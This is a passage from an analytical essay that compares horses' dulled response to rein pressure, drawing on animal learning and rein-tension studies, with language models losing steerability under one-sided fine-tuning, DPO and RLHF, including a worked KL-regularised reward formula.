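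These rats may also have learned that shock signals a reward, which could explain why they kept running through strong shocks even if they had not become indifferent to them. Both experiments paired shock with reward, and Solomon notes that punishment can then become a signal that a reward is coming. He describes cats that learned to eat within five seconds of a shock when the shock came before the food, whereas cats that were shocked while already eating became afraid and were slow to eat there again.

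Gradual introduction also has limits. *Anaesthesia for pigs, sheep, goats and cattle involved in biomedical research*, a set of European guidelines for laboratories, warns that animals will not habituate to extreme treatment. It also advises against exposing them from the start to the full intensity of something they may find unpleasant.

### After a strong stimulus, a weaker one

Experiments that lower the intensity come closer to the riders' question. Hake, Azrin and Oxford (1967) punished squirrel monkeys with shocks of rising and falling intensity. At any given intensity, the shock suppressed behaviour more when intensity was falling than when it was rising. If strong shocks had made the monkeys less sensitive to weaker ones, the shock should have suppressed behaviour less when intensity was falling. Part of the effect may come from slow recovery, since a monkey that has stopped responding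 has little chance to find out that the punishment is now milder.

Experiments on rats have had mixed results. In another experiment that Brimer reviews, Black, Adamson and Bevan let rats escape from shock ten times in one apparatus and, ten minutes later, ten more times in another, where the shock was always of medium strength. In the second apparatus, rats that had started with a weak shock ran fastest, and rats that had started with a strong one ran more slowly than those that had medium shock both times. The hard-mouth story predicts this result. But Baron and colleagues gave rats three minutes of strong shock on each of two days, and weeks or months later these rats learned to escape better than untreated rats did, even when the test shock was only a fifth as strong as the original. The dulling in the first experiment may have been a brief contrast effect, like lukewarm water feeling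 cool after a hot bath.

An experiment by Kamin looks at first like firmer evidence of dulling. Rats pressed a lever for food, and over ten days some received occasional shocks without warning. Kamin then played a three-minute noise before each shock. Rats normally learn within four or five pairings to stop pressing when they hear the noise, but those shocked earlier learned much more slowly, and stronger earlier shocks slowed them more.

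Brimer set out to compare different patterns of earlier shock but came to doubt that the rats had become used to the shocks. The unannounced shocks had made them press the lever less in general. For several days they pressed more when the warning noise came, and only later showed the usual drop. On this account, the rats learned slowly because the noise temporarily released behaviour that the earlier shocks had suppressed. A researcher who looked only at their response to the warning would have concluded that they no longer minded being shocked.

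Strong stimuli can also make animals more responsive. Painful foot shocks increase rats' startle at a sound, and *Modulation of physiological reflexes by pain* reports that the increase seems to be larger after stronger shocks. Götz and Janik (2011), in *Repeated elicitation of the acoustic startle reflex leads to sensitisation*, found a longer-lasting effect in grey seals. They played short, sudden bursts of noise to seven captive seals that were taking fish from an underwater feeder. Five flinched, and by the third session they were spending most of their time out of the water. With each further session, the odds that a burst would make them flee rose about 2.3-fold. The other two seals got used to the noise and kept feeding.

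The suddenness of the noise seems to have mattered more than its loudness. Götz and Janik also played sounds to two other seals, this time reaching the same peak level in 100 milliseconds instead of 5. Both seals habituated to these slower sounds, then became increasingly wary when the sudden ones began. This test used only two animals, both in the same order, but it suggests that a stimulus's abruptness matters as well as its strength.

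In the main experiment, a faint sound with less than a ten-thousandth of the burst's power came two seconds before each burst. From the sixth session, this sound alone reliably made the five seals flee. It had barely affected the two seals that never flinched. The strong stimuli had therefore made the animals more responsive to a faint cue, because the cue predicted the bursts. But the seals had learned to panic at the cue, and a horse that bolts at a touch of the leg is no easier to steer than one that ignores it.

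Weak punishment can also work well without strong punishment to back it up. Solomon describes an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer in which rats learned one route to food, were punished for using it, and then found a second route. They did not go back to the first. He writes that even very mild punishment can have lasting effects when an animal has such an alternative.

These animal studies therefore give only limited support to premise 4, that escalation makes the loss of responsiveness worse. Gradual escalation does seem to weaken the effect of strong stimuli, so a rider who gradually increases the pressure may end up with a horse that tolerates a very hard pull. A hard mouth, however, is a weak response to a light pull. The two problems could occur together, but Davis and Wagner, Miller, and Ponce and colleagues all finished by testing the strong stimulus. A direct test would first teach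 animals to follow a faint cue, then expose one group to rising pressure and another to the same total amount of steady pressure, and finally retest both groups with the faint cue.

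## Pressure and release in horse training

Horse trainers use rising pressure every day, but unlike most laboratory experimenters, they let the animal end it. When the rein tightens and the horse steps back, the trainer slackens the rein. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which means removing something unpleasant when a behaviour occurs so that the behaviour becomes more likely. "Negative" refers only to the removal, but horse people, and even some researchers, tend to hear it as "bad", so McLean and Christensen want to rename it "subtraction reinforcement". Punishment aims to make a behaviour less likely, usually by adding something unpleasant.

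Premise 1, that unreleased pressure dulls animals to light cues, describes misapplied negative reinforcement. Trainers who apply negative reinforcement correctly still escalate pressure a good deal.

### How a heavy pull can teach a light one

Suppose a trainer wants a horse to step back. She closes her fingers lightly on the reins, and the horse stands still. Over the next few seconds she steadily increases the tension. If the horse raises its head, opens its mouth or pushes its nose forward, she keeps increasing it. When the horse lifts a front hoof to step back, she releases the tension at once. After a short rest she begins again with the same light touch.

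The horse learns from the release which movement ends the pressure, and from the order of events that a light touch comes just before a heavy pull. After enough repetitions, it steps back at the light touch and avoids the heavy pull. Eisersiö, Yngvesson and colleagues (2021), in *A rein tension signal can be reduced by half*, describe the light pressure as a signal that predicts the stronger pressure. Götz and Janik's seals learned to flee from a faint sound for a similar reason, but a horse in training has a more useful response available, which is to step back.

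Escalation within one attempt can therefore make a horse lighter, provided that the light touch always comes first. The horse can't learn a light signal from a trainer who starts with a heavy pull, and it learns that a touch means nothing if the trainer never follows up when it ignores one. Stepping back gains the horse nothing if the tension continues afterward, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that a late release can even punish the right response, because the discomfort goes on.

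Keeping the pull short also helps. Eisersiö and colleagues warn that if it lasts too long, the horse may not connect the light touch at the start with the release at the end. Difficult tasks lead to longer pulls because the horse takes longer to find the right response. In hindsight, the team thought they should have started by releasing the rein when the horse shifted its weight, before asking for a full step.

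### Measurements of horses stepping back

Their experiment followed the procedure above. It used 20 horses from a Swedish equestrian centre, where students rode them every day. A handler stood beside each horse and gave it eight signals, a minute apart, with a bridle and bit, and eight more with a soft halter that pressed on the nose. Half of the horses started with the bridle and half with the halter. A meter on the reins recorded the highest tension in newtons (N), added across both reins, before the horse stepped back. Ten newtons is roughly the weight of one kilogram.

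The table gives the median tension, and the median time that the horse took to respond.

| Headstall | First signal | Eighth signal | Eighth signal, for horses that wore this headstall second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridle | 35 N, 6 s | 17 N, 2.6 s | 10 N, 1.6 s |
| Halter | 25 N, 5 s | 15 N, 2.3 s | 10 N, 1.6 s |

The pull needed with the bridle fell by half in eight attempts, and it fell further when the horses changed headstalls. Their learning carried over from pressure on the nose to pressure in the mouth, and vice versa.

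The team's companion paper on the same sessions, *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* (2021), reports that the handler released the tension within a second of the horse's first step in 91% of signals with the bridle and 92% with the halter. In 18% of the 320 signals, the horse was stepping back while the handler was still picking up the reins, before the signal had properly begun. The tension at that stage peaked at about 9 N on average.

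After repeatedly feeling rising pressure, these horses needed less of it to step back. They may have become more sensitive to a lighter pull, or they may only have become quicker to respond. Because the handler increased the tension over time, a horse that stepped back sooner also felt less of it. Dividing the tensions in the table by the times gives a rise of between 5 and 6.5 N per second in every case. The handler therefore seems to have raised the tension at about the same rate throughout, and quicker responses could account for most of the fall. The earlier experiment by Fenner and colleagues leaves the same uncertainty, because total tension fell but average tension did not. A handler could test this by holding the reins at a constant 5 N and counting how many horses stepped back.

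The horses that moved before the signal are better evidence of a response to a slight cue, though that cue may not have come from the reins. The handler had to lift both arms to pick up the reins, and a horse could learn to step back when it saw this, much as Clever Hans responded to people's posture.

The experiment also had no group of horses trained without release, so it shows that the necessary tension falls when release is prompt, but not how much of the fall is due to the release. All of the horses had stepped back for people before, and some may have been remembering what the signal meant. One researcher handled all the horses and scored the videos. The training was also far from finished. Even with the second headstall, the horses responded promptly to a slack rein, with no head tossing or other distractions, only 43% of the time.

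Fenner and colleagues had a comparison group, although for a different question. Before the backing trials, 31 of their 68 horses, chosen at random, spent eight minutes learning to turn their heads in response to a pull on one rein. The handler increased the tension until the horse gave way, then released it. The other 37 horses stood for eight minutes while the handler moved from side to side. If rein pressure itself made horses less responsive, the first group should have needed heavier pulls in the trials that followed. Tension did not differ significantly between the groups, and fewer of the horses with the extra practice tossed their heads (71%, against 89%). Eight minutes is a short time, and the pressure always ended when the horse gave way. The result is some evidence that released pressure doesn't reduce responsiveness, but it doesn't show what unreleased pressure does.

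### When riders let go

Release is harder to time from the saddle. A rider slowing a horse from a trot to a walk resists its movement through the reins, and has to decide whether to release the pressure when the horse first tries to slow or once it is walking.

Egenvall and colleagues compared these two methods in a 2012 pilot study with horses aged three and four, which *What is reinforced?* (Eisersiö, Egenvall and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The tension rose above 30 N per rein in 19% of transitions when the rider released the pressure at the horse's first attempt, and in 38% when the rider waited for the completed response. The horses also showed less conflict behaviour, such as pulling against the reins, when the release came early.

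Of these studies, this one comes closest to an experimental test of premise 1, because the researchers set the timing of the release. But a rider who waits for a completed walk holds the reins for longer, which gives more time to reach 30 N even if the horse is no less responsive than before. The figures show that riders use more rein pressure when they release late. Retesting both groups with the same light signal the next day would show whether late release also makes the horse need a stronger signal.

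The 2025 study looked at when riders release the reins if nobody tells them when to do it. Nine students rode the same eight school horses, making eight transitions from trot to walk on each. After a fault in a tension meter, 568 transitions remained. In 70% of them the rider released the reins while the horse was changing gait, in 19% while it was still trotting, and in 11% once it was walking.

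Horses took about 0.28 seconds longer to respond when the rider released the reins before the horse began to change gait than when the release came later. This is a noticeable delay given the median response time of 1.3 seconds. Late release caused no such delay. The result seems to conflict with the view that the sooner the release comes, the better. The researchers suggest that horses whose reins went slack while they were still trotting were less motivated to finish the change, or unsure whether a slower trot was enough.

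That may be right, but the pattern could also arise without any effect of release on the horse. Suppose a rider always holds the reins for one second. A quick horse is already changing gait when she lets go, while a slow one is still trotting. The slow responses are then counted as "early release" because they were slow. Because the riders chose when to let go, the study cannot separate this explanation from the researchers'.

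The late releases were also only slightly late. Half of them came within 0.04 seconds of the start of the walk, and none came more than 0.6 seconds after it. The change of gait usually took about half a second. In the backing experiment, the same team counted a release within one second as immediate, and most of these releases would count as immediate by that standard. The horses in this study experienced small differences in the timing of a fairly prompt release, whereas premise 1 is about a rider who keeps pulling.

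Late release did go with heavier pressure. The median combined tension on the two reins during the change of gait was 54 N when the rider released late, 43 N when she released during the change and 37 N when she released early. This is partly true by definition, since a rider who has not yet released is still pulling. The median tension did not fall over the eight transitions, though the maximum was lower on the fifth and eighth than on the first (88 N against 98 N). These were experienced horses that slowed from trot to walk every day, so they probably had little left to learn.

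Riders differed a good deal in when they released the pressure. One released early in 25 of her 64 transitions and late in 3, while another, riding the same horses, released early in 2 and late in 15. A school horse can therefore learn something different from the same signal depending on who is riding it.

### What a "heavy mouth" might be

McLean and Christensen's account is the main source for premise 1 in the scientific literature on riding. They argue that horses develop heavy mouths and lazy sides when they habituate to relentless pressure without release. They add that a horse unable to control the pressure may develop some degree of learned helplessness. They have long experience and the account is plausible, but they cite no experiment to support the causal claim.

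Other writers make similar statements. The International Society for Equitation Science warns trainers that "constant cueing or pressure can lead to diminished responses and stress". Fenner and colleagues write that habituation to rein pressure leaves horses unresponsive to light pressure. *The use of a rein tension device to compare different training methods*, a study of neck position in walking horses, notes that training by negative reinforcement may lead to habituation to rein tension, citing earlier publications. Each source presents the claim as advice or as background to a study of something else. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but these statements are not tests of it.

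Habituation is also more likely with rein contact than with a painful pull, because animals habituate more readily to weak stimuli. Many riders keep a constant light tension on the reins, and they want the horse to ignore it and respond only when it increases. McLean and Christensen call this a conundrum for both horse and rider, because the boundary between the pressure to ignore and the pressure to obey keeps shifting.

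In the 2025 study, the median tension in each rein was about 22 N at the trot and 30 N during the signal to slow, a rise of about 8 N. *Rein Tension Signals Elicit Different Behavioral Responses* cites an earlier finding that rein tension swings by 15 to 20 N within every stride when the rider sits to the trot. The horse therefore has to notice a rise that is smaller than the ordinary swing in tension, and it may miss the signal even if nothing is wrong with its mouth.

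Some horses that feel heavy in the hand may have learned to resist the bit. In the backing experiment, rein tension was about 20 N higher when a horse pushed its head forward or down, and the researchers doubt that the horses were doing this for the first time. A hard enough push can pull the reins out of a rider's hands, which relieves the pressure and gives the horse good reason to push again. This is negative reinforcement of the wrong response. Such a horse still notices the bit, but on a graph of compliance it would look the same as a horse that had stopped noticing it.

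McLean and Christensen suggest that a horse may also develop a heavy mouth because it finds the rider's leg, spur or whip more unpleasant than the bit. When two pressures compete, they write, the horse habituates to the milder one, which in this case would be the bit. Distraction can also make a horse seem heavy. Horses that were sniffing their surroundings during the backing signal also needed about 20 N more.

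Some evidence suggests that horses do not easily get used to rein pressure when they can avoid it. Piccolo and Kienapfel (2019), in *Voluntary Rein Tension in Horses When Moving Unridden in a Dressage Frame*, describe an experiment by Christensen and colleagues in which young horses that had never worn a bridle could reach food by stretching against the reins. The horses pulled with a mean of 10.2 N in the first test, 6.0 N in the second and 5.7 N in the third. If they had been getting used to the pressure, they should have tolerated at least as much as before, so they seem to have learned to avoid it instead. But each horse set the pressure itself and could end it by drawing back its head, so this too was pressure with release.

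Piccolo and Kienapfel's study suggests that much of the tension in the reins comes from the rider. They measured rein tension in 13 horses, first moving loose in a round pen with fixed side reins holding the head in a dressage position, then ridden by their usual riders with the head in the same position. Peak tension averaged 7.5 N without a rider and 24 N with one. Signs of conflict, mostly tail swishing, rose from 2 a minute to 11. Piccolo and Kienapfel conclude that people could ride even supposedly "hard mouthed" horses with fairly low tension if they introduced the rein signals properly.

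This conclusion goes beyond the data. The researchers did not identify any hard-mouthed horses or retrain any. The unridden test always came first and in a different place, and a rider adds weight as well as pulling on the reins. The horse also seems to affect the tension, because horses that took more unridden tended to take more with a rider (a correlation of 0.70). Still, if heavy riding had badly dulled some of these horses' mouths, one might expect a few to lean hard on the side reins, but the unridden figures varied little.

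Riders' impressions may not be a good guide to how much force a horse needs. In *How Driveability Is Conceptualised in Harness Racing*, Nyberg, Pökelmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Swedish trainers and drivers, who agreed closely that a good horse is calm and responds at once. But the paper cites an earlier study in which drivers' ratings of how easily a horse handled were unrelated to measured rein tension. Horses that drivers believed to be heavier on the reins tended to get better ratings. Someone who calls a horse heavy-mouthed may be describing the feel of the contact, or how well they get on with the horse, as much as the force needed to stop it.

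### Comparing horses with different riders

If unreleased pressure makes horses less responsive, those with clumsy riders should respond least. McKenzie and colleagues' survey gave only mixed support to the related idea that horses with more riders are less responsive, and the differences were tiny. With each step up in the number of riders, scores were about 1.5% higher for reluctance to speed up and 1.7% lower for difficulty in slowing.

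The riders' skill made a larger difference, in the direction premise 1 predicts. Horses of self-described advanced riders scored about 30% lower for reluctance to speed up and 18% lower for difficulty in slowing than horses of self-described beginners. Beginners presumably release pressure late and grip with their legs by accident. But self-described beginners rated only 29 of the 1,819 horses, people were judging their own horses, and skilled riders may choose more responsive horses or teach them better in ways unrelated to release.

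The same survey found that older horses were easier to speed up and slow down, and more responsive to the reins. They had presumably felt many more pulls than the young ones. This counts against the idea that years of accumulated pressure alone make a horse stop responding, although owners may have parted with the horses that responded badly before they grew old.

The backing experiment found a slight trend in the opposite direction. The ten horses aged four and five tended to respond sooner and to lighter tension than the ten older horses, and the researchers wondered whether years of being ridden by students had habituated the older ones. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

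*Horses' Tactile Reactivity Differs According to the Type of Work* (Rochais, Lerch and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring a threshold. The researchers touched 60 horses with nylon threads of known stiffness and noted whether the skin twitched, as it does when a fly lands. The two thinnest threads pressed with 0.008 and 0.02 grams, and the two thickest with 1 and 300 grams. The 14 horses that worked only in riding lessons twitched at an average of 3.2 of the 12 touches with thin threads. The 6 that worked only in therapy sessions, for people with disabilities or social difficulties, averaged 7.2. The groups did not differ significantly in their response to the thick threads.

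This response curve fits a raised threshold, where weak cues fail and strong ones still work. The researchers instead suspect that irregular brushing had made the therapy horses more sensitive. Without a group of horses that did no work, one can't tell which group had changed. Six horses is also a very small sample. And a skin twitch is a reflex, whereas a horse learns to move off from the rider's leg, so a horse might feel very light touches and still ignore its rider.

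### How well premise 1 stands up

Premise 1 is probably true, but the evidence for it comes more from learning theory than from measurements on horses. When stepping back no longer ends the pressure, extinction should make the horse less likely to step back. No study discussed here tracked this process. The controlled experiments used pressure that ended when the horse responded, or varied how promptly it ended, and the comparisons between horses with different riders or different work are correlational. The claim that unreleased pressure causes a lasting loss of response to light cues is an inference by experts.

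A direct test would start with horses that reliably step back at 5 N. One group would still get release after each correct response. Each horse in the other group would be paired with one in the first and get the same pulls for the same length of time, whatever it did. Both groups would then get the 5 N signal again. They would also get a voice command they had learned earlier, because a horse that ignored both would have a wider problem than a heavy mouth. Researchers may be reluctant to run this test because it would deliberately subject some horses to discomfort they could not escape.

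It is also unclear how long the dulling would last. The Swedish school horses needed 35 N at the first signal with the bridle, but only about 10 N by the end of a single session. If years of student riders caused part of that initial dullness, that part went away quickly. But much of it may have come from unfamiliarity with the task, so this is weak evidence about recovery.

For the larger argument, whether the pressure stops when the horse responds seems to matter more than how strong the pressure is or how steeply it rises. This counts against premise 4, that escalation makes things worse, at least when the escalation happens within one attempt and ends in release. It also narrows the comparison with language models, because a heavily corrected model resembles a hard-mouthed horse only if the correction continued after the model had followed the instruction.

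## Training that pushes one way whatever the user asks

Training is one-sided when its reward favours the same behaviour whatever the prompt asks for. This is the closest equivalent in language model training to a rider who keeps pulling on the reins. If a company's raters prefer long answers even when the user asks for a short one, a model that follows the request earns less reward than one that ignores it, and further training makes short answers increasingly rare.

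If heavier correction ever makes a model need stronger instructions, as premise 3 claims, it should do so when training pushes one way whatever the user asks. The training objective is simple enough that we can work out the expected effect mathematically, and researchers have also run the experiment.

### What the reward does to the response curve

RLHF rewards good answers and penalises drift from the starting model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the quantity to maximise, for a prompt x, as

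E[r(x, y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here π is the model in training and π_base is the model it started from. The first term is the average reward r of the answers y that the model gives. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, which is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the corrective pressure, because a larger β makes drift cheaper. (Some papers and software define β the other way up, so that a larger value means a tighter restraint.)

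The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. To check that nothing does better, one can rewrite the objective as (1/β)·[log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. The first part is the same for every model, and the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

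Now suppose there are only two possible answers, a short one and a long one, and the long one always earns Δ more reward. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

π*(short)/π*(long) = [π_base(short)/π_base(long)]·exp(−βΔ)

Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds of a short answer fall by βΔ. If the starting model had the response curve P = σ(a + b·s), the trained model has P = σ(a + b·s − βΔ). The table applies this formula to the baseline model used earlier, with a = −1 and b = 1.5.

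| βΔ | Threshold | No cue | Gentle | Plain | Forceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 27% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 12% | 38% | 73% | 98% |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2% | 8% | 27% | 88% |
| 6 | 4.67 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% | 27% |

The row for βΔ = 3 is the earlier model with a raised threshold and unchanged gain, the version that most resembled a hard-mouthed horse. The algebra therefore produces the pattern riders describe, where light cues fail first and heavy ones still work, even though it includes nothing like habituation.

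A small reward gap can be enough. The reward models that Dierking's team trained on unanimous preferences had median gaps (Δ) between 0.08 and 0.50, depending on the topic. βΔ is therefore at most 2.5 at β = 5, but ranges from 1.6 to 10 at β = 20.

A model trained this way only partly resembles a horse that has stopped feeling the rein. The push in DPO fades as training succeeds, so one-sided training can have a kind of release, but it comes when the model has learned to favour one answer whatever the user asks. The model is closer to a horse that learns to lean on the bit because leaning pulls the reins out of the rider's hands.

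### What the formula takes for granted

The most important assumption is that Δ stays the same whatever the user asks. If raters preferred short answers whenever someone requested them, Δ would change sign on those prompts, and under the same formula the model would become more responsive.

The formula also describes the end point of ideal training, and real training usually stops earlier. Plain supervised fine-tuning has no penalty for drift. Its ideal end point gives the target answer a probability of 1, so only the number of training steps limits the shift. Real answers also don't come in only two kinds, but this matters less, because the log-odds still fall by at least βΔ if every long answer gets at least Δ more reward than every short one.

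The formula is also limited because it treats each prompt separately. If the training data contain no requests for short answers, then under the formula, training doesn't change the model's behaviour on prompts that do. But a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a push on one kind of prompt can spread to others. An experiment would be needed to find out whether it spreads to prompts that ask for the opposite behaviour.

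### Training models to take one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism or comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for clear plans. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

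For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, making twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, then DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama. To vary the pressure, they saved copies of the models throughout training and, for DPO and RLHF, repeated the runs with different values of β. Training covered 1,417 questions, each in two answer orders, and the same side was always correct. The test used 1,536 other questions, including every question about work and family, two subjects the researchers left out of training.

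They then tested each model's default behaviour by asking the test questions with no hint about which side to take, and asked them again with instructions to take each side in turn. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the requested side both times. A model that ignores instructions would score zero on this measure, and one that guesses would score about 25%.

Before training, Llama was steerable on 88% of the test questions. This fell to 27% after 48 small updates of supervised fine-tuning and to 0.9% after all three passes through the data. By then the model took the trained side by default on practically every question. Steerability also fell to about 1% on work and family, the two subjects missing from the training data. Training had therefore changed something more general than memorised answers, though all the questions came from one benchmark with a single format.

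The results for DPO follow the formula fairly well. GPT-4.1 mini took the trained side by default almost all the time at every value of β. Steerability was above 80% at the lowest pressure (β = 0.5) and below 25% at the highest (β = 20). A moderate shift, as in the row for βΔ = 3, is enough to determine the default side while a strong instruction still works.

Models became one-sided even when raters disagreed. In some of the RLHF runs, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions to simulate a quarter of raters disagreeing. The reward model still scored the majority's side higher on most questions. At the highest pressure, the language model's default answers favored the majority's side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when preferences were unanimous. This fell to 70% when 45% of the preferences were flipped. Ordinary disagreement among raters may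 do little to protect the minority view unless the split is nearly even.

### Answers in the model's own words

These figures come from multiple-choice questions, but most users don't ask a chatbot to choose between two lettered options. The researchers therefore removed the options and had the models explain their view in a few sentences. Another model scored each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and 7 was full agreement with the requested side.

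Supervised fine-tuning had much less effect on these answers. When Llama was told to take the side opposed to training, its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.94 after 48 updates and ended at 5.12, about halfway to neutral. Its score stayed around 6.6 when it was told to take the trained side. Late in training, Llama chose the trained option on nearly every multiple-choice question under either instruction, but its free-form answers still leaned towards the side it was told to take. GPT-4.1 mini showed a decline only late in training, in the last two saved copies.

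The multiple-choice result therefore overstates how much a user would notice. All the training was multiple-choice, so the habit was presumably strongest there. The score also held steady when requests were towards the trained side, which suggests a specific habit rather than a general insensitivity to instructions.

RLHF produced a larger free-form loss, with the average score over both instructions falling to between 4.3 and 5.5. Contrary to the formula's prediction, the models under the least pressure mostly ended up the least steerable. The average was 4.31 at β = 10 and 5.38 at β = 1,000. The loss followed the length of training rather than β.

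The setup of the RLHF runs may explain this. The objective compared only the two listed options, so the drift penalty did not stop probability from shifting to other text. At β = 10, the finished models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-form answers as malformed. Some of the lost steerability may be general damage from long training, which a drift penalty covering the whole vocabulary, as is usual in RLHF, might have prevented. With only one run at each setting, it is also hard to tell how much of the variation is chance.

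### Can't or won't

A model that fails to take the requested side may be unable to tell which option that is, or it may be able to tell and choose the other one anyway. To distinguish these cases, the researchers gave the models the same questions and principles but asked which option better matched the principle. The prompt explained that this was not a question about the model's own preference.

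The recognition test also counted a question only if the model was right for both sides. Llama's score fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning, about as fast as its steerability fell. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. The researchers conclude that most of the loss in steerability comes from inability and a small share from refusal.

The formula gives no reason to expect a drop in the recognition score. It predicts that a model becomes less likely to act on the opposing value, but a model can still recognize a value it rarely acts on. If the model's preferences had merely shifted, its steerability should have fallen while its recognition score stayed the same.

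A less drastic explanation than lost knowledge is that training taught the model to choose a certain kind of option whenever a prompt lists two, whatever the prompt asks it to do with them. This would still be a shift in log-odds, but it would have spread to a task where the trained preference is irrelevant. The recognition test can't rule this out, because a model that always picks the trained option scores zero whether or not it can tell the options apart. The free-form answers favour this explanation, because a model that argues for the opposing side in its own words must still have some idea of what that side is.

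The researchers' smaller experiment with survey questions also counts against the explanation that the model simply can't do what it is asked. They trained Llama towards the majority views of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, on questions where the two groups disagree. Before training, the model followed both instructions on 46% of the political questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%. So on at least 33% of the questions, it followed the instructions despite failing a test meant to measure whether it could. Training lowered steerability to 31% and raised recognition to 33%. If poor recognition were what made the model hard to steer, steerability should have risen with recognition.

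### Restoring the lost steerability

The researchers then trained the finished Llama models further, using only recognition questions with the correct answers for both sides. The table gives averages over the twelve runs.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
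| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form steering score (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

A few updates brought most of the recovery, and the models largely kept the default from their first training. In two of the twelve runs, though, that default weakened to 74% and 35%. A model can have a strong habit and still change its behaviour when asked, so developers may want to control the strength of the habit and the response to requests separately.

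The quick recovery suggests that one-sided training had hidden the ability to take the other side rather than destroyed it. It doesn't prove that better recognition caused the recovery. The recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts, as Dierking and colleagues acknowledge. The correct answer in the retraining also depended on the principle stated in the prompt, so the models may simply have learned to use that part of the prompt again. The retraining also did some harm. Afterwards, the judge accepted 87% of the free-form answers on average, but only 21% in one run.

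The paper also proposes a way to keep the default from collapsing in the first place. The developer decides how often each side should appear, and training adds a second penalty for departing from that mix. A constant, η, sets its strength, with a smaller η giving a stronger penalty. If t is the target mix in log-odds and there are only two sides, the paper's solution gives

log-odds = (1 − α)·(a + b·s − βΔ) + α·t, with α = β/(β + η)

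The shift caused by the reward is now (1 − α)·βΔ, which never exceeds ηΔ however large β is. But the factor (1 − α) also multiplies the gain, b. If β and η are equal, each extra unit of cue strength has half as much effect as before, and if β is much larger than η, instructions have hardly any effect. A fixed mix would therefore protect the less-favoured side by making the model less responsive to requests for either side. The researchers intend the target only for prompts where several views are appropriate, so a developer could avoid this problem by omitting the target when a user has asked for a particular side. In two preliminary trials, their method moved the default mix closer to the target on one dimension while reward training pushed the model to one side on another dimension. They did not test whether the models stayed steerable.

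### How forceful the instructions were

The steering prompts in these experiments were forceful rather than gentle. The multiple-choice version included the instruction "You MUST follow the decision principle without exception" and a statement that any answer inconsistent with the principle was wrong. The free-form version was nearly as forceful.

Using only orders in capitals strengthens the result in one way, because if such an order no longer works, a mild hint almost certainly doesn't either. But a raised threshold should show most clearly early in training, and the experiment didn't measure responses to gentle requests at any stage. With only one strength of instruction, it's also impossible to tell whether the gain stayed the same, as the formula predicts. Testing the same saved models with "maybe lean towards the cautious option" and a few intermediate wordings would settle this with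 little extra work.

The experiment also does not test premise 4. The pressure built up because the researchers applied more of the same training, at a constant learning rate in the Llama and Gemma runs. The values of β came from separate runs that each started from the original model. A test of escalation would raise the pressure within a single run and compare the result with the same total amount of steady training.

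Even so, this is the best evidence for premise 3. The same models became harder to steer as one-sided training went on, and in the multiple-choice tests they lost steerability faster when the restraint was weaker. The training covered only one side of one cultural disagreement, and the researchers say they did not mean it to represent deployed models, whose training combines many aims.

### Released models compared with their base models

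*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary training has a similar effect by comparing three released, instruction-trained models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B) with the base models they were trained from. Each prompt described a task and gave examples, such as one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model had to predict the next answer. To do well, it had to work out what that person would say rather than give its usual guess. The prompts contained no orders, so the examples were arguably a milder cue than any of the instructions in the previous experiment.

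Instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, with no significant difference in nearly all the rest. Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what such training rewards. On ordinary tests with one correct answer, the instruction-trained models did better more often than they did worse. The loss was therefore fairly specific to tasks where the prompt has to override what the model would otherwise assume.

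The effect on accuracy was also small. On questions from the World Values Survey, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% for Gemma, from 41.1% to 40.6% for Qwen and from 41.6% to 39.4% for Llama. Confidence changed more. On the same questions, the typical gap between Gemma's stated probabilities and how often it was right grew from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. An overconfident model responds less to evidence in one sense, because its probabilities stay close to 0 or 1, but most of the time it would still give the user the same answer as the base model.

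On other tasks, instruction training made the models far more responsive. When given a description of what to produce and no examples, the instruction-trained models gave a valid answer more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 20% for the base models. This agrees with Hoscilowicz's finding that instruction training more than doubled a Qwen model's response to explicit text. The training seems to have made these models better at following explicit prompts and slightly worse at inferring an unusual preference from examples.

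Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction training may create assumptions too strong for examples to override, perhaps because so much of it uses tasks with a single right answer. That would be a mild form of one-sided training, but they leave the explanation to future work. A released model also differs from its base model by several training stages, so comparing the two can't show which stage mattered or whether more of it would have made the problem worse.

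Their remedy was to train base models on many tasks where the right distribution of answers depends on the description and examples. In 15 comparisons on new multiple-choice tasks, the resulting models were about as accurate as the base models in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. The same training removed most of the excess error in assigning probabilities from models that had already been through instruction training, much as recognition training helped Llama. But when people judged answers to ordinary chat prompts, the models trained this way often missed specific requirements such as "In five words". Their developers had not trained them for chat, so this weakness may be easy to fix.

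### A comparison of training stages

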